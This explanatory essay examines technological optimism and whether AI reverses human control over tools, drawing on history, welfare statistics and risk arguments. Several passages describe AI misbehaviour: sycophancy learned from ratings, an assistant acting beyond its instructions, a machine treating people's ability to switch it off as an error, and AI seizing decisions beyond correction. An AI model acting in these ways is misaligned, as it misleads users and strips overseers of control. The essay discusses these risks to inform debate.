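# Technological optimism and the claim that AI reverses human control over tools

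## What technological optimists claim, and what it would mean for a tool to control its user

Technological optimism is the view that the effects of technology, weighted by their probability, are favourable enough to welcome it. Most optimists point out that as new machines, medicines and crops arrived, incomes rose and people lived longer, and they see no reason why this should stop. Matt Ridley, a British science writer, calls his own version rational optimism, a name that fits anyone whose optimism rests on evidence and argument rather than temperament. Some dissenters share this optimism about vaccines and tractors but expect artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out differently. In their view, AI acts on the people who use it and can decide for itself what to do next.

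A kitchen knife does nothing until someone picks it up and decides what to cut. An AI system asked to book a cheap flight may search four sites, reject two flights with bad connections, choose a night departure and pay for it without the traveller choosing any of those steps. In a Davos talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the example of a knife to argue that AI is an agent. Optimists and dissenters disagree about how much the difference between a knife and such a system matters.

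### What an optimist has to believe

The philosopher John Danaher defines a techno-optimist as someone who thinks that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs replied that this definition is too strict. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is an optimist, whether or not she thinks the world contains more good than bad. Königs also rejects the simpler definition, that an optimist believes technology makes things better, because hardly anyone is in a position to know that. People usually have only a rough idea of the possible outcomes and their odds. He therefore defines an optimist as someone who finds those outcomes and odds favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to things staying as they are.

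The definition helps classify mixed cases. In a thought experiment, Königs imagines a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and about a 20% chance of ending humankind. Someone who believes these odds expects the technology to turn out well. Königs still counts this person as a pessimist, and says that calling such odds grounds for optimism would seem like a cynical joke.

Königs gives no arithmetic, but the calculation is simple. If there is an 80 percent chance of a benefit G and a 20 percent chance of extinction, with a loss L, the expected value is 0.8G − 0.2L. This is positive only if G is more than a quarter of L, and few benefits are a quarter as large as the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. If the risk is one in a thousand, G need only exceed 1/999 of L, so it is much less clear whether the risk outweighs the benefit. Königs leaves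 open how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome the technology. The answer depends on values as well as facts, so two people with identical forecasts can disagree.

A person can therefore be optimistic about technology as a whole and pessimistic about AI without contradicting herself. Two people can also agree that AI will probably go well and still take opposite sides in the debate.

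Königs's definition doesn't mention control. If people lose their say over what happens to them, that counts as one outcome among others, such as cured diseases and lost jobs, and each reader has to decide how bad it is. Someone who cares only about comfort and health might not consider it bad at all.

### Tools, agents and the reversal of control

Here, a tool is something that acts only when a person uses it, and only in the way they use it. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person deciding each one. By this definition, the flight-booking system is an agent even if it has no consciousness or will. Many devices fall between the two. A thermostat switches the boiler on at four in the morning while the owner sleeps, but it follows a rule that a person set in advance, and it cannot change that rule.

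A reversal of control means that a technology comes to direct people instead of being directed by them. People who claim that this happens can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that AI controls its users may mean that it changes what they believe, want or can do. For example, a man asks a chat assistant whether he was right to shout at his brother, gets a warm and well-argued yes, and does not ring to apologise. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), Michael Sacasas argues that AI influences even people who are on their guard. He calls AI an environment because it keeps affecting the people inside it, unlike a tool, which they can pick up and put down. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. But his claim could be true even if AI is not an agent, and he makes the same claim about smartphones and social media.

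They may mean that the system does things nobody asked for, including to other people. The Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* gives a hypothetical case. A user asks an assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. The neighbour changes her mind, the user cancels, and the screen shows the task as stopped. But a work order has already reached the contractor, and an automatic reminder still goes out the next morning. This is close to an ordinary software fault. It would be a clearer example if the assistant had found no free appointment and signed the neighbour up with a different firm without being asked.

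Or they may mean displacement, in which people lose their say because institutions no longer need their work or judgement. Suppose a housing office lets software rank its applicants and, some years later, has no clerk left who knows the rules well enough to overrule the ranking. An applicant with an unusual case now has nobody to appeal to. This can happen without the software persuading anyone of anything or doing more than the office bought it to do.

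### Whom does the system serve?

When a system changes a user's mind, it may be serving the user, the company or person who deployed it, or no one. Suppose a woman opens a chat window to cancel her gym membership but decides to keep it. The assistant may have served her by pointing out that her contract ends next month and that leaving early costs more. Or the gym may have instructed it to retain customers, in which case control has passed from her to other people, as it did with salesmen long before AI. It is also possible that neither she nor the gym wanted this result, and that the assistant argued as it did because of some quirk in its training.

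The case with the quirk is the only one in which a machine steers a person on nobody's behalf. In 1973, the social critic Ivan Illich asked about both this kind of control and control by a tool's creator. According to Brake's *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Illich wanted to know whether the user controls the tool or whether the tool, and by extension its creator, controls the user. The phrase "by extension" matters because a tool can steer its user without serving its creator, as in the case with the quirk.

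The answer "no one" sounds odd until one knows how companies make chat assistants. They start with a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. From these choices they build a second program that gives every answer a score, so that a bigger gap in score between two answers means that people would more often pick the higher one. Finally they adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Ratings are only part of the training, but they bring a problem with them, which is that people reward what they like to hear as well as what is true. Suppose, to invent some figures, that raters prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with them over one that corrects them 55 times in 100. In the usual formula the gap in score is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about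 0.2. That is small, but the adjustment runs over a great many answers and this part of it always pushes the same way. What can come out is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. No engineer has to want it. (A company that notices flattered customers coming back more often may be slow to remove it, of course, and at that point "no one" becomes a less convincing answer.)

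An assistant of this kind only produces text. It becomes an agent when a company connects that text to other software. The assistant writes a request in a fixed format, for example for a web search or a payment. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result, which the assistant uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the assistant treats the job as finished. Engineers call these requests "tool calls", a confusing name because a system becomes less of a tool itself as it gains more of these tools. *Offloading Ourselves*, in The New Atlantis, describes coding agents as having "a kind of agency" for this reason. The underlying model can be the same one as before, with the habits it learned from ratings.

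### The complaint before AI

People complained that tools had mastered their users long before any tool could choose its own next step. The best-known version is in *Walden* (1854), where the American essayist Henry David Thoreau wrote that "men have become the tools of their tools." He had already written the sentence in his journal on 14 July 1845, according to the Walden Woods Project's *Henry David Thoreau Quotations*. He was thinking of possessions such as farms and houses, whose upkeep takes over the owner's day. The man who used to pick fruit when he was hungry, he wrote, has become a farmer, and the man who stood under a tree for shelter now keeps house.

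Karl Marx made the complaint more exact in *Capital Volume One* (1867) by applying it to the factory. He argued that a craftsman sets the pace of his tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of" the worker, who has to follow its movements. The machine also takes over the worker's skill, so he loses much of his power to bargain. Marx quotes factory masters reminding their workers that anyone could be taught the job in six months.

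Yet Marx thought that a machine such as the power-loom served its owner, and he did not blame the machine itself. He drew on two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, who admired the factory system. In one, workers tend a set of machines, which Marx thought could be true of any large-scale use of machinery. In the other, workers are organs of a vast automaton, which he thought was true of machinery when capitalists used it. Writing about the Luddites, the English machine-breakers, he said that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves.

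In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines come to control people without an owner directing them. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed most of its machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded it to do so. Its writer is alarmed by how fast machines improve, not by any existing machine. He acknowledges the objection that machines exist only because they serve human wants, and that people scrap any machine that fails to. But he replies that anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind competitors who do, so people end up doing the machines' struggling for them, and the machines "serve that they may rule". He expects no revolt, because he thinks most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better and cheaper food and clothing. Some will even argue that a well-kept domestic animal has a better life than a wild one. A reader who agrees with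 them could call the outcome favourable, which is the same gap in Königs's definition.

An opponent in the novel answers that machines are only extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal". He loses the debate, and the country gives up every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler is writing satire, and his analogies are loose, as when the treatise attributes cunning to a potato. But the argument from competition still holds, because it does not depend on machines having minds.

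The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about machines that learn and, unlike a farm or a loom, choose their own moves. In the subtitle of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that such machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, reproduces two of his illustrations. One is a machine that plans wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation. The other is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because it does what he asked but brings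 far more water than he wanted.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the older complaint that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school might buy tests to find out what its pupils know and end up teaching whatever the tests can measure. This can happen without the tests making any decisions or anyone intending harm.

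Some optimists find it reassuring that this fear is so old. Evan Zimmerman (2026), who co-founded an AI start-up and founded a venture capital firm, presents the fear of AI as a retelling of one found in Greek myth and in the Jewish legend of the golem, a clay protector that escapes its maker's control. Following Aristotle, he holds that the things people make have only the purpose their makers give them. He concludes that people who find themselves cogs in a machine can build cogs to replace themselves, or build another machine.

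An old fear can still be sound, and the history of this one is more mixed than Zimmerman allows. Thoreau and Marx were describing influence and displacement, and they may well have had a point. Neither was describing a thing that chooses, so the fact that farms and looms never acted on their own is weak evidence about something that might. Zimmerman himself finds it no wonder that people fear AI. He asks what machine is more likely to seize control than one with its own desires, and such a machine would not fit Aristotle's description.

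## The historical record behind technological optimism

For most of history, about half of all children died before the age of 15. Today about 4 percent do. Optimists have no stronger evidence than this decline. *Mortality in the past* (2019), published by the statistics site Our World in Data, takes its early figures from old registers and skeletons. Sweden opened the first national statistics office in 1749, and its records show that 40 percent of children died before 15 between 1750 and 1780. Graves in Peru and Mallorca suggest that about half did, as do studies of hunter-gatherers.

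These are snapshots, but slow population growth in the past supports them. Couples had well over four children on average. If most of those children had lived to have families, the population would have at least doubled every generation, but it barely grew. As late as 1950, one child in four died.

Child mortality, which UN agencies usually measure as deaths before the age of five, has fallen 60 percent since 1990, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). Even so, 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and the annual decline in the rate has slowed from 3.9 percent between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 percent since. Data are also scarcer where death rates are highest. The 20 countries with the highest rates have 44 percent of the deaths but supply 11 percent of the data points, while high-income countries have 1 percent of the deaths and supply 22 percent.

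Life expectancy has also improved. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives a world average of 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Each figure is the average number of years a newborn would live if that year's death rates at every age never changed. Deaths in infancy lower the average sharply. If half of all newborns died at birth and the other half lived to 64, life expectancy would be 32, though nobody would die at that age. But fewer infant deaths explain only part of the rise since 1900, because people of all ages now live longer.

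### Counting the poor

Poverty is harder to measure, because someone has to decide who counts as poor. The World Bank converts the poverty lines that low-income countries set for themselves into a unit that buys the same amount everywhere, then takes the median. In the Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the median of 23 national lines was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04 a day. The Bank rounded this to $3.00, which replaced the old line of $2.15.

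The new poverty line raised the World Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that a line adjusted only for inflation would have put about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024, compared with 817 million under the new one. The change still makes the optimists' trend look better, because it added 6 percentage points to the poverty rate for 1990 but only 1.5 to the rate for 2022. The Bank now estimates that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between those years, up from its earlier estimate of 1.3 billion.

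The World Bank's *Poverty* counts about 2.3 billion people below the new extreme poverty line in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. It also warns that progress has stopped and that the number will be higher in 2030 than it is now unless growth picks up.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Matt Ridley said that about half the world was extremely poor when he was born and about 9 percent is today. He was using an older poverty line, but the World Bank's figures for the new one are close. Its *Extreme Poverty* puts the share at around 60 percent in 1950, with a warning that estimates for the early decades are very uncertain, and an update from the World Bank (2026) puts it at 10.4 percent in 2024.

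Hardly any household surveys exist for earlier periods, so historians have to reconstruct what people could afford. Michail Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, does this by pricing a basket of basic needs. He finds that more than half the world's population was extremely poor for 135 years after 1820. That share had halved by 2001, and it halved again in only 13 more years.

Critics dispute the starting points. In *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel objects to older series that infer poverty from national income. One such series implies that about 40 percent of Americans were extremely poor in 1820, whereas the economic historian Robert Allen estimates a figure close to zero from what people consumed.

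A larger disagreement concerns China, which contributed more than any other country to the fall in extreme poverty since 1990. In *Capitalist Reforms and Extreme Poverty in China* (2023), Dylan Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel compared incomes with the local prices of food, fuel and shelter. They estimated that on average under 6 percent of Chinese people were extremely poor in the 1980s, when the state still kept necessities cheap, and that the rate rose sharply in the 1990s as prices increased. If they are right, the World Bank's figure for 1990 is much too high. The child mortality figures aren't open to a comparable dispute, because counting deaths doesn't require choosing a poverty line.

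### How much of the gain came from technology

The UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation (UN IGME) credits the fall in child mortality since 1990 to investment in immunisation, health services, newborn care and nutrition, but its *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy* lists clean water, sanitation, antibiotics, vaccines and economic growth among the causes of longer lives, also without estimating their shares.

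Some researchers have estimated how much particular causes contributed to longer lives. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancy in the 1930s and again in the 1960s. At the same level of income, people lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He concluded that rising income explained only 10 to 25 percent of the worldwide gain, and that the rest came from measures that didn't require a country to get richer, such as vaccines, insecticides and public health campaigns. Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet* that vaccination accounts for 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality since 1974.

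Estimates of this kind can be unreliable. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect.

Even with perfect data, researchers could not divide the credit neatly between technology and institutions, because each depends on the other. Suppose a vaccine protects 90 percent of the children who receive it. If a weak health service reaches 10 percent of children, the vaccine protects 9 percent of all children. If a better service reaches 80 percent, it protects 72 percent. Only the health service differs between the two cases, but the extra 63 percentage points also depend on the vaccine, without which neither service would protect anyone.

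The same problem arises with poverty. The World Bank credits most of the fall in poverty to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. China's growth used imported machinery and better seeds, but it also followed reforms that let farmers sell their surplus and allowed private firms. Optimists disagree about the underlying cause. Ridley stresses trade, the economist Julian Simon stressed human ingenuity, and the physicist David Deutsch stresses the growth of knowledge.

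### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Simon offered to bet any doubter that the inflation-adjusted price of a raw material would fall, and he let the doubter choose the material and a date at least a year away. The biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted, together with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make resources scarcer, and he had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade.

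Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. The terms favoured Ehrlich, who could lose $1,000 at most, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

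World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket now cost about $424, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was also lucky with the timing of the bet. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about three in five of them. The investor Paul Kedrosky did a similar exercise for recent decades and counted eight wins for Simon in the ten bets starting in the 1980s, but four in the ten starting in the 1990s.

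This does not mean that metals have become steadily scarcer. If a price rises 10 percent in each of six decades and falls 20 percent in each of the other four, it ends the century about 27 percent lower, although someone who bet on a rise every decade would have won six of the ten bets. So a single decade is weak evidence for either man's theory.

Metal prices are a poor measure of human welfare, as Simon knew. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider challenged him to bet on 15 other trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined because these trends measured people's surroundings, and he wanted to bet on how people fared.

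### Alarms about new media and machines

The famine Ehrlich predicted is one of many forecast disasters that did not happen, and some optimists cite these failed predictions as a reason to discount new warnings. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben studied how such warnings come about. She cites a 1941 paper in which the doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Eighty years later, parents had much the same worries about smartphones, and few still worried about radio.

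Orben describes a four-stage cycle. A new technology spreads among the young, and adults become alarmed. Politicians, under pressure to act, ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from nothing, because earlier research was about a different device and produced little theory. Good evidence takes years to gather, and before it arrives, a newer technology has caught the public's attention and the cycle begins again.

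Her account explains why alarms keep coming back, but it doesn't establish that they were wrong. If research always arrives too late to settle the matter, then people stopped asking whether the radio dramas did any harm before anyone found out. Lists of past panics are also skewed, because they leave out the warnings that proved correct, which are remembered as science.

The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comic books turned children into delinquents, and American publishers soon agreed to censor themselves. In a 2012 article, Carol Tilley compared the book with Wertham's case notes and found that he had altered and exaggerated what his young patients told him. This discredits his evidence but leaves open how comics affected their readers.

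Hopes for new media have also failed. Ridley told the Hoover Institution that he had been "too starry eyed" about social media, which he had expected to help people see each other's point of view. He compared his optimism to the early enthusiasm for radio, which dictators later used for propaganda.

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) measured radio's political effect in Germany by comparing districts with good and poor reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive them. Once Hitler became chancellor and his party took over the stations, reception helped the Nazis. Listeners had the same sets throughout. This was serious influence on users, in the previous section's terms, but the people who controlled the transmitter decided whom it helped.

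Alarms about machines have mostly concerned jobs. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth reviewed two centuries of these alarms in 2015 and found that the lasting mass unemployment people feared never came, but that workers whose trades disappeared often suffered badly, sometimes for the rest of their lives.

### Good on average, bad in particular

Those workers illustrate a point the American journalist Matthew Yglesias makes in an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring. He agrees that technology has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that each new technology is good. He accuses the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen of committing this fallacy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

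Yglesias points out that fentanyl makers have become far more productive over the past decade, which nobody welcomes. Matches were a good invention, but cigarettes were not. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the people already living in the Americas. "You can't answer specific questions at such a high level of generality," he writes.

This logic is hard to fault, because an average can rise while some of its parts do great damage, as long as the other parts do more good. A comment beneath the essay offers a more modest optimism, in which some inventions do harm but activists and officials are bad at predicting which ones. Optimists can add that societies notice harmful technologies and fix them. Andreessen goes further and claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused.

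#### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking. American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and the makers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General called a conference.

The scientists Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust from leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public. A government committee saw no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the industry.

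Outsiders eventually showed that Hamilton and Henderson were right. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had come across the problem while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency had by then ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, and the manufacturers had sued to block the order and lost. Another invention, the catalytic converter, also helped. Carmakers began fitting converters in 1975 to reduce other pollution, and leaded fuel ruins them. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

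The optimist is right that people found the harm from leaded petrol and corrected it, partly with new technology. But the ban came 71 years after the first public warnings. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person. Even once drivers could choose unleaded petrol, children living beside main roads had no say in which kind they bought.

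The case of leaded petrol also gives mixed support to readers who distrust officials. Officials allowed the fuel back on sale in 1926 but took it off the market half a century later, despite opposition from the companies that made it.

#### Wages in the early factories

In Britain, the harm came from how slowly the benefits reached workers. Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Much of the difference went to the owners of mills and machines as profit. On Allen's account, the lag lasted for most people's entire working lives. A girl who started in a cotton mill at age ten in 1790 would have been 60 before wages began to catch up. Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising faster, so the length of the lag is disputed.

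Allen attributes the recovery to owners reinvesting their profits until there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. If so, nobody set out to fix the problem, but other harms of the factories did need legislation. An 1833 act barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce it, and an 1847 act limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day.

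The workers had little say in this. Cotton weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons turned them down in 1808. The law banned trade unions until 1824, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death. Most working men could not vote before 1867, and working women could not until the twentieth century. The workers' grandchildren lived better than they had, which supports the optimists' case, but the gains came too late for weavers who had already died.

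### What the averages leave out

Life expectancy in the United States rose by more than fifteen years between 1923 and 1996, while leaded petrol was on sale there. Nobody could have discovered the harm from leaded petrol by looking at that figure. Only a large catastrophe, such as the famine of China's Great Leap Forward or the AIDS epidemic in southern Africa, is visible in life expectancy figures. Long-run averages are therefore poor evidence about any single technology, though they are good evidence that the technologies of the past two centuries, together with the institutions that spread and restrained them, left most people much better off.

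The three series also don't record who made the decisions. A vaccination adds the same amount to life expectancy whether the child's parents asked for it or the state insisted on it. If people had grown healthier and richer while losing all influence over how they lived, the series would look the same.

In the cases of harm, people both sought correction and resisted it. Kehoe's sponsors defended leaded petrol, and mill owners fought limits on working hours. Removing lead from petrol was slow even though the lead itself could not resist. The record therefore supports a favourable estimate for technologies that people operate, but it cannot show how long correction would take if the technology could act to prevent it.

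## When past gains from technology justify optimism about AI

There are two ways to argue from the historical record to optimism about AI. The first, which needs less theory, is induction: new technologies have mostly turned out well, so the next one probably will too. This works only if AI is enough like earlier technologies. The second starts from an explanation of why life improved, then asks whether the same cause will still work when machines choose their own steps.

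### Counting technologies

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, and we considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely before the first trial, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If 100 technologies have arrived and none has caused a global catastrophe, s is 0 and n is 100, so the chance that the next one will is 1/102, or about 1 percent.

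That probability is high for an outcome as bad as extinction. At those odds, an optimist in Königs's sense has to believe that the benefits are at least 1/101 as large as the harm of extinction. The cumulative risk is much higher. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next 100 technologies causes a catastrophe is 100/201, or just under half.

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to make the estimate, largely determines the answer. Someone who counts every patented gadget has millions of trials and gets a tiny risk. Someone who counts only inventions powerful enough to kill a large part of humanity might list ten, which gives 1/12, or about 8 percent. If AI is the first of its kind, n is 0 and the formula gives 1/2, which only reflects our initial ignorance.

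Some people who welcome most technology but fear AI argue that "technology" is too mixed to be a useful reference class. They call grouping such unlike things together a "bucket error". Ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses are all technologies, and we can learn little about any of them from the average effect of the whole group, as Yglesias also argued. Optimists tend to leave out inventions that governments have banned or restricted, such as chemical weapons. AI could also be classed as a weapon or, once it matches human intelligence, an alien mind, and each label would lead to a different forecast.

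Defenders of the optimistic rule reply that a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be useful. Most of us think lying is wrong but sometimes justified, and the rule against it reminds us to look for a strong reason before we lie. Similarly, "technology is good" puts the burden of proof on people who predict disaster. That seems fair, especially if people are as biased against new inventions as these defenders believe. Some also argue that nobody can yet examine an AI that matches human intelligence, so technology as a whole is the only class with any data. This argument is less convincing, because knowing little about such an AI is no reason to assume it resembles the average technology.

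Someone could also accept the rule and still oppose building such an AI soon. As with the technology in Königs's thought experiment, good odds may not justify the risk, especially when nobody could undo the mistake.

### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, none of them black, but they cannot put a ball back in the urn, since they cannot un-invent a technology.

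Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe count nuclear weapons as a grey ball in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. A nuclear weapon needs rare material and a large industrial effort, so most people who might want one can't get it. They imagine a world where glass, metal and an electric current would be enough to make one. Even if civilisation there collapsed and rose again, people would remember the method or rediscover it. They think it was luck that real nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

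Laplace's formula assumes that every draw comes from the same mix of balls, but the mix may change. In a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one reader suggests that some white balls lighten the ones still in the urn. For example, medical advances over the past century have made a human-caused pandemic less dangerous. But the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), argues that as people understand the world better, small groups gain more power to do harm as well as good. If he is right, the early draws were safer than later ones. Both effects may be real, and nobody can tell from past draws which will be stronger.

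A further problem is that only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 planets that each invent 100 technologies. If each technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, about 366 planets survive all 100. If the risk is 0.1 percent, about 905 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet find that no past technology caused extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians may count their own existence as evidence that the risk was low.

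This difficulty affects only disasters that leave nobody to record them. A technology that killed a quarter of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, so the fact that none has done so is some evidence for optimism.

### Why life improved

Ridley, Simon and Deutsch all try to explain progress, so they don't have to rely on a count of past technologies. If an explanation is right and its conditions still hold, it supports optimism even about something new. The case for optimism about AI then depends largely on whether people have to be the ones who notice and correct mistakes.

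*The Rational Optimist* (2010) by Ridley attributes past gains from technology to exchange. Trade lets people specialise and combine ideas from different places into new ones. One of his examples is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, its few thousand inhabitants stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Ridley thinks they had too few people to exchange ideas with, though archaeologists disagree about the cause.

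Ridley's mechanism, in which ideas combine through exchange, could also work among machines, perhaps much faster than among people. But exchange benefits people because they can refuse a bad deal. A farmer whose plough breaks in its first season buys the next one from a different smith, and the bad smith has to improve or close. If software agents bought and sold for other software agents, trade and invention might flourish without anyone checking whether people were better off, so people might not benefit.

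In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that shortages lead to innovation. When more people or higher incomes make a material scarce, its price rises, and inventors and businesses try to profit by finding more of it or replacing it. Some fail, but others find a solution that leaves everyone better off than before the shortage. In the nineteenth century, for example, makers of billiard balls worried about the supply of ivory, and the search for a substitute led to celluloid, one of the first plastics. Simon concluded that people are the most important resource because they solve shortages of all the others.

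A machine that can invent things adds to the supply of problem-solvers, which is a reason for optimism on Simon's argument. But Simon's inventors respond to prices, and prices reflect what people with money want. If AI did most of the work and most people had little income, inventors would have less reason to solve those people's problems. Prices also don't reflect harms that no one pays for. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned children without causing a shortage that would have led refiners to replace it.

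Deutsch's account is the most general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow, if they create the right knowledge. They create it by guessing, criticising their guesses and dropping the bad ones. He therefore values institutions that make mistakes easy to find and undo. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he judges a political system by how well it lets people remove bad rulers and policies without violence. He does not claim that people will find each solution in time, and he discusses Athens and Florence as places where a promising tradition of criticism ended.

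Deutsch also holds that a machine with general intelligence would be a person, as able to create and criticise ideas as any human. So his mechanism doesn't require the critics to be human, but it benefits humans only if the critics count harm to humans as an error. A machine with some other goal could be excellent at finding mistakes in its own plans, and it might count people's ability to switch it off as one of them.

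#### When correction works

Nielsen describes what he calls a safety loop, in which people notice a harm and change the technology or the rules. The loop runs quickly when customers can see the danger. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned from its failures and built much safer aircraft.

People correct a technology's harms more slowly when those harms are spread out or hard to see. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs removed the danger of ammonia leaks but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to discover the damage. Governments then agreed to phase CFCs out. It helped that DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and stood to profit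 from the change.

In both cases, people could still act after discovering the mistake. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people would not have that chance with an AI that could do every economically valuable task better than they can. They expect such a system to take over the most important decisions, and people could then no longer interfere with it. Its goals would therefore have to be right on the first critical try, with "no room for trial and error".

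Whether Deutsch's optimism extends to AI depends largely on whether people can learn from its early failures. They can if weaker systems fail in small ways first, and for the same reasons that stronger ones would. Nielsen thinks small failures may help in a similar way in biology, where companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against lists of known pathogens. He suggests that some harmless misuse could keep the companies alert, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. But he says the present checks are easy to evade and will protect people only if the defenders learn faster than the attackers. With AI, too, a small failure helps only if someone recognises it and acts on it before a large one.

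### How much risk is worth taking

Whether we should accept the risk from AI depends on how much the benefits are worth, as well as on how large the risk is. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, studies this question with models in which AI either makes people far richer or kills them all. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones began with a rough calculation and was surprised by the result.

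In his first model, a planner who cares about everyone equally decides how many years, T, to run an AI. Each year of running the AI raises consumption at rate g and carries an extinction risk of δ. Consumption therefore grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new standard of living for ever.

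The planner also needs a measure of how good it is to live at a given level of consumption, c. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

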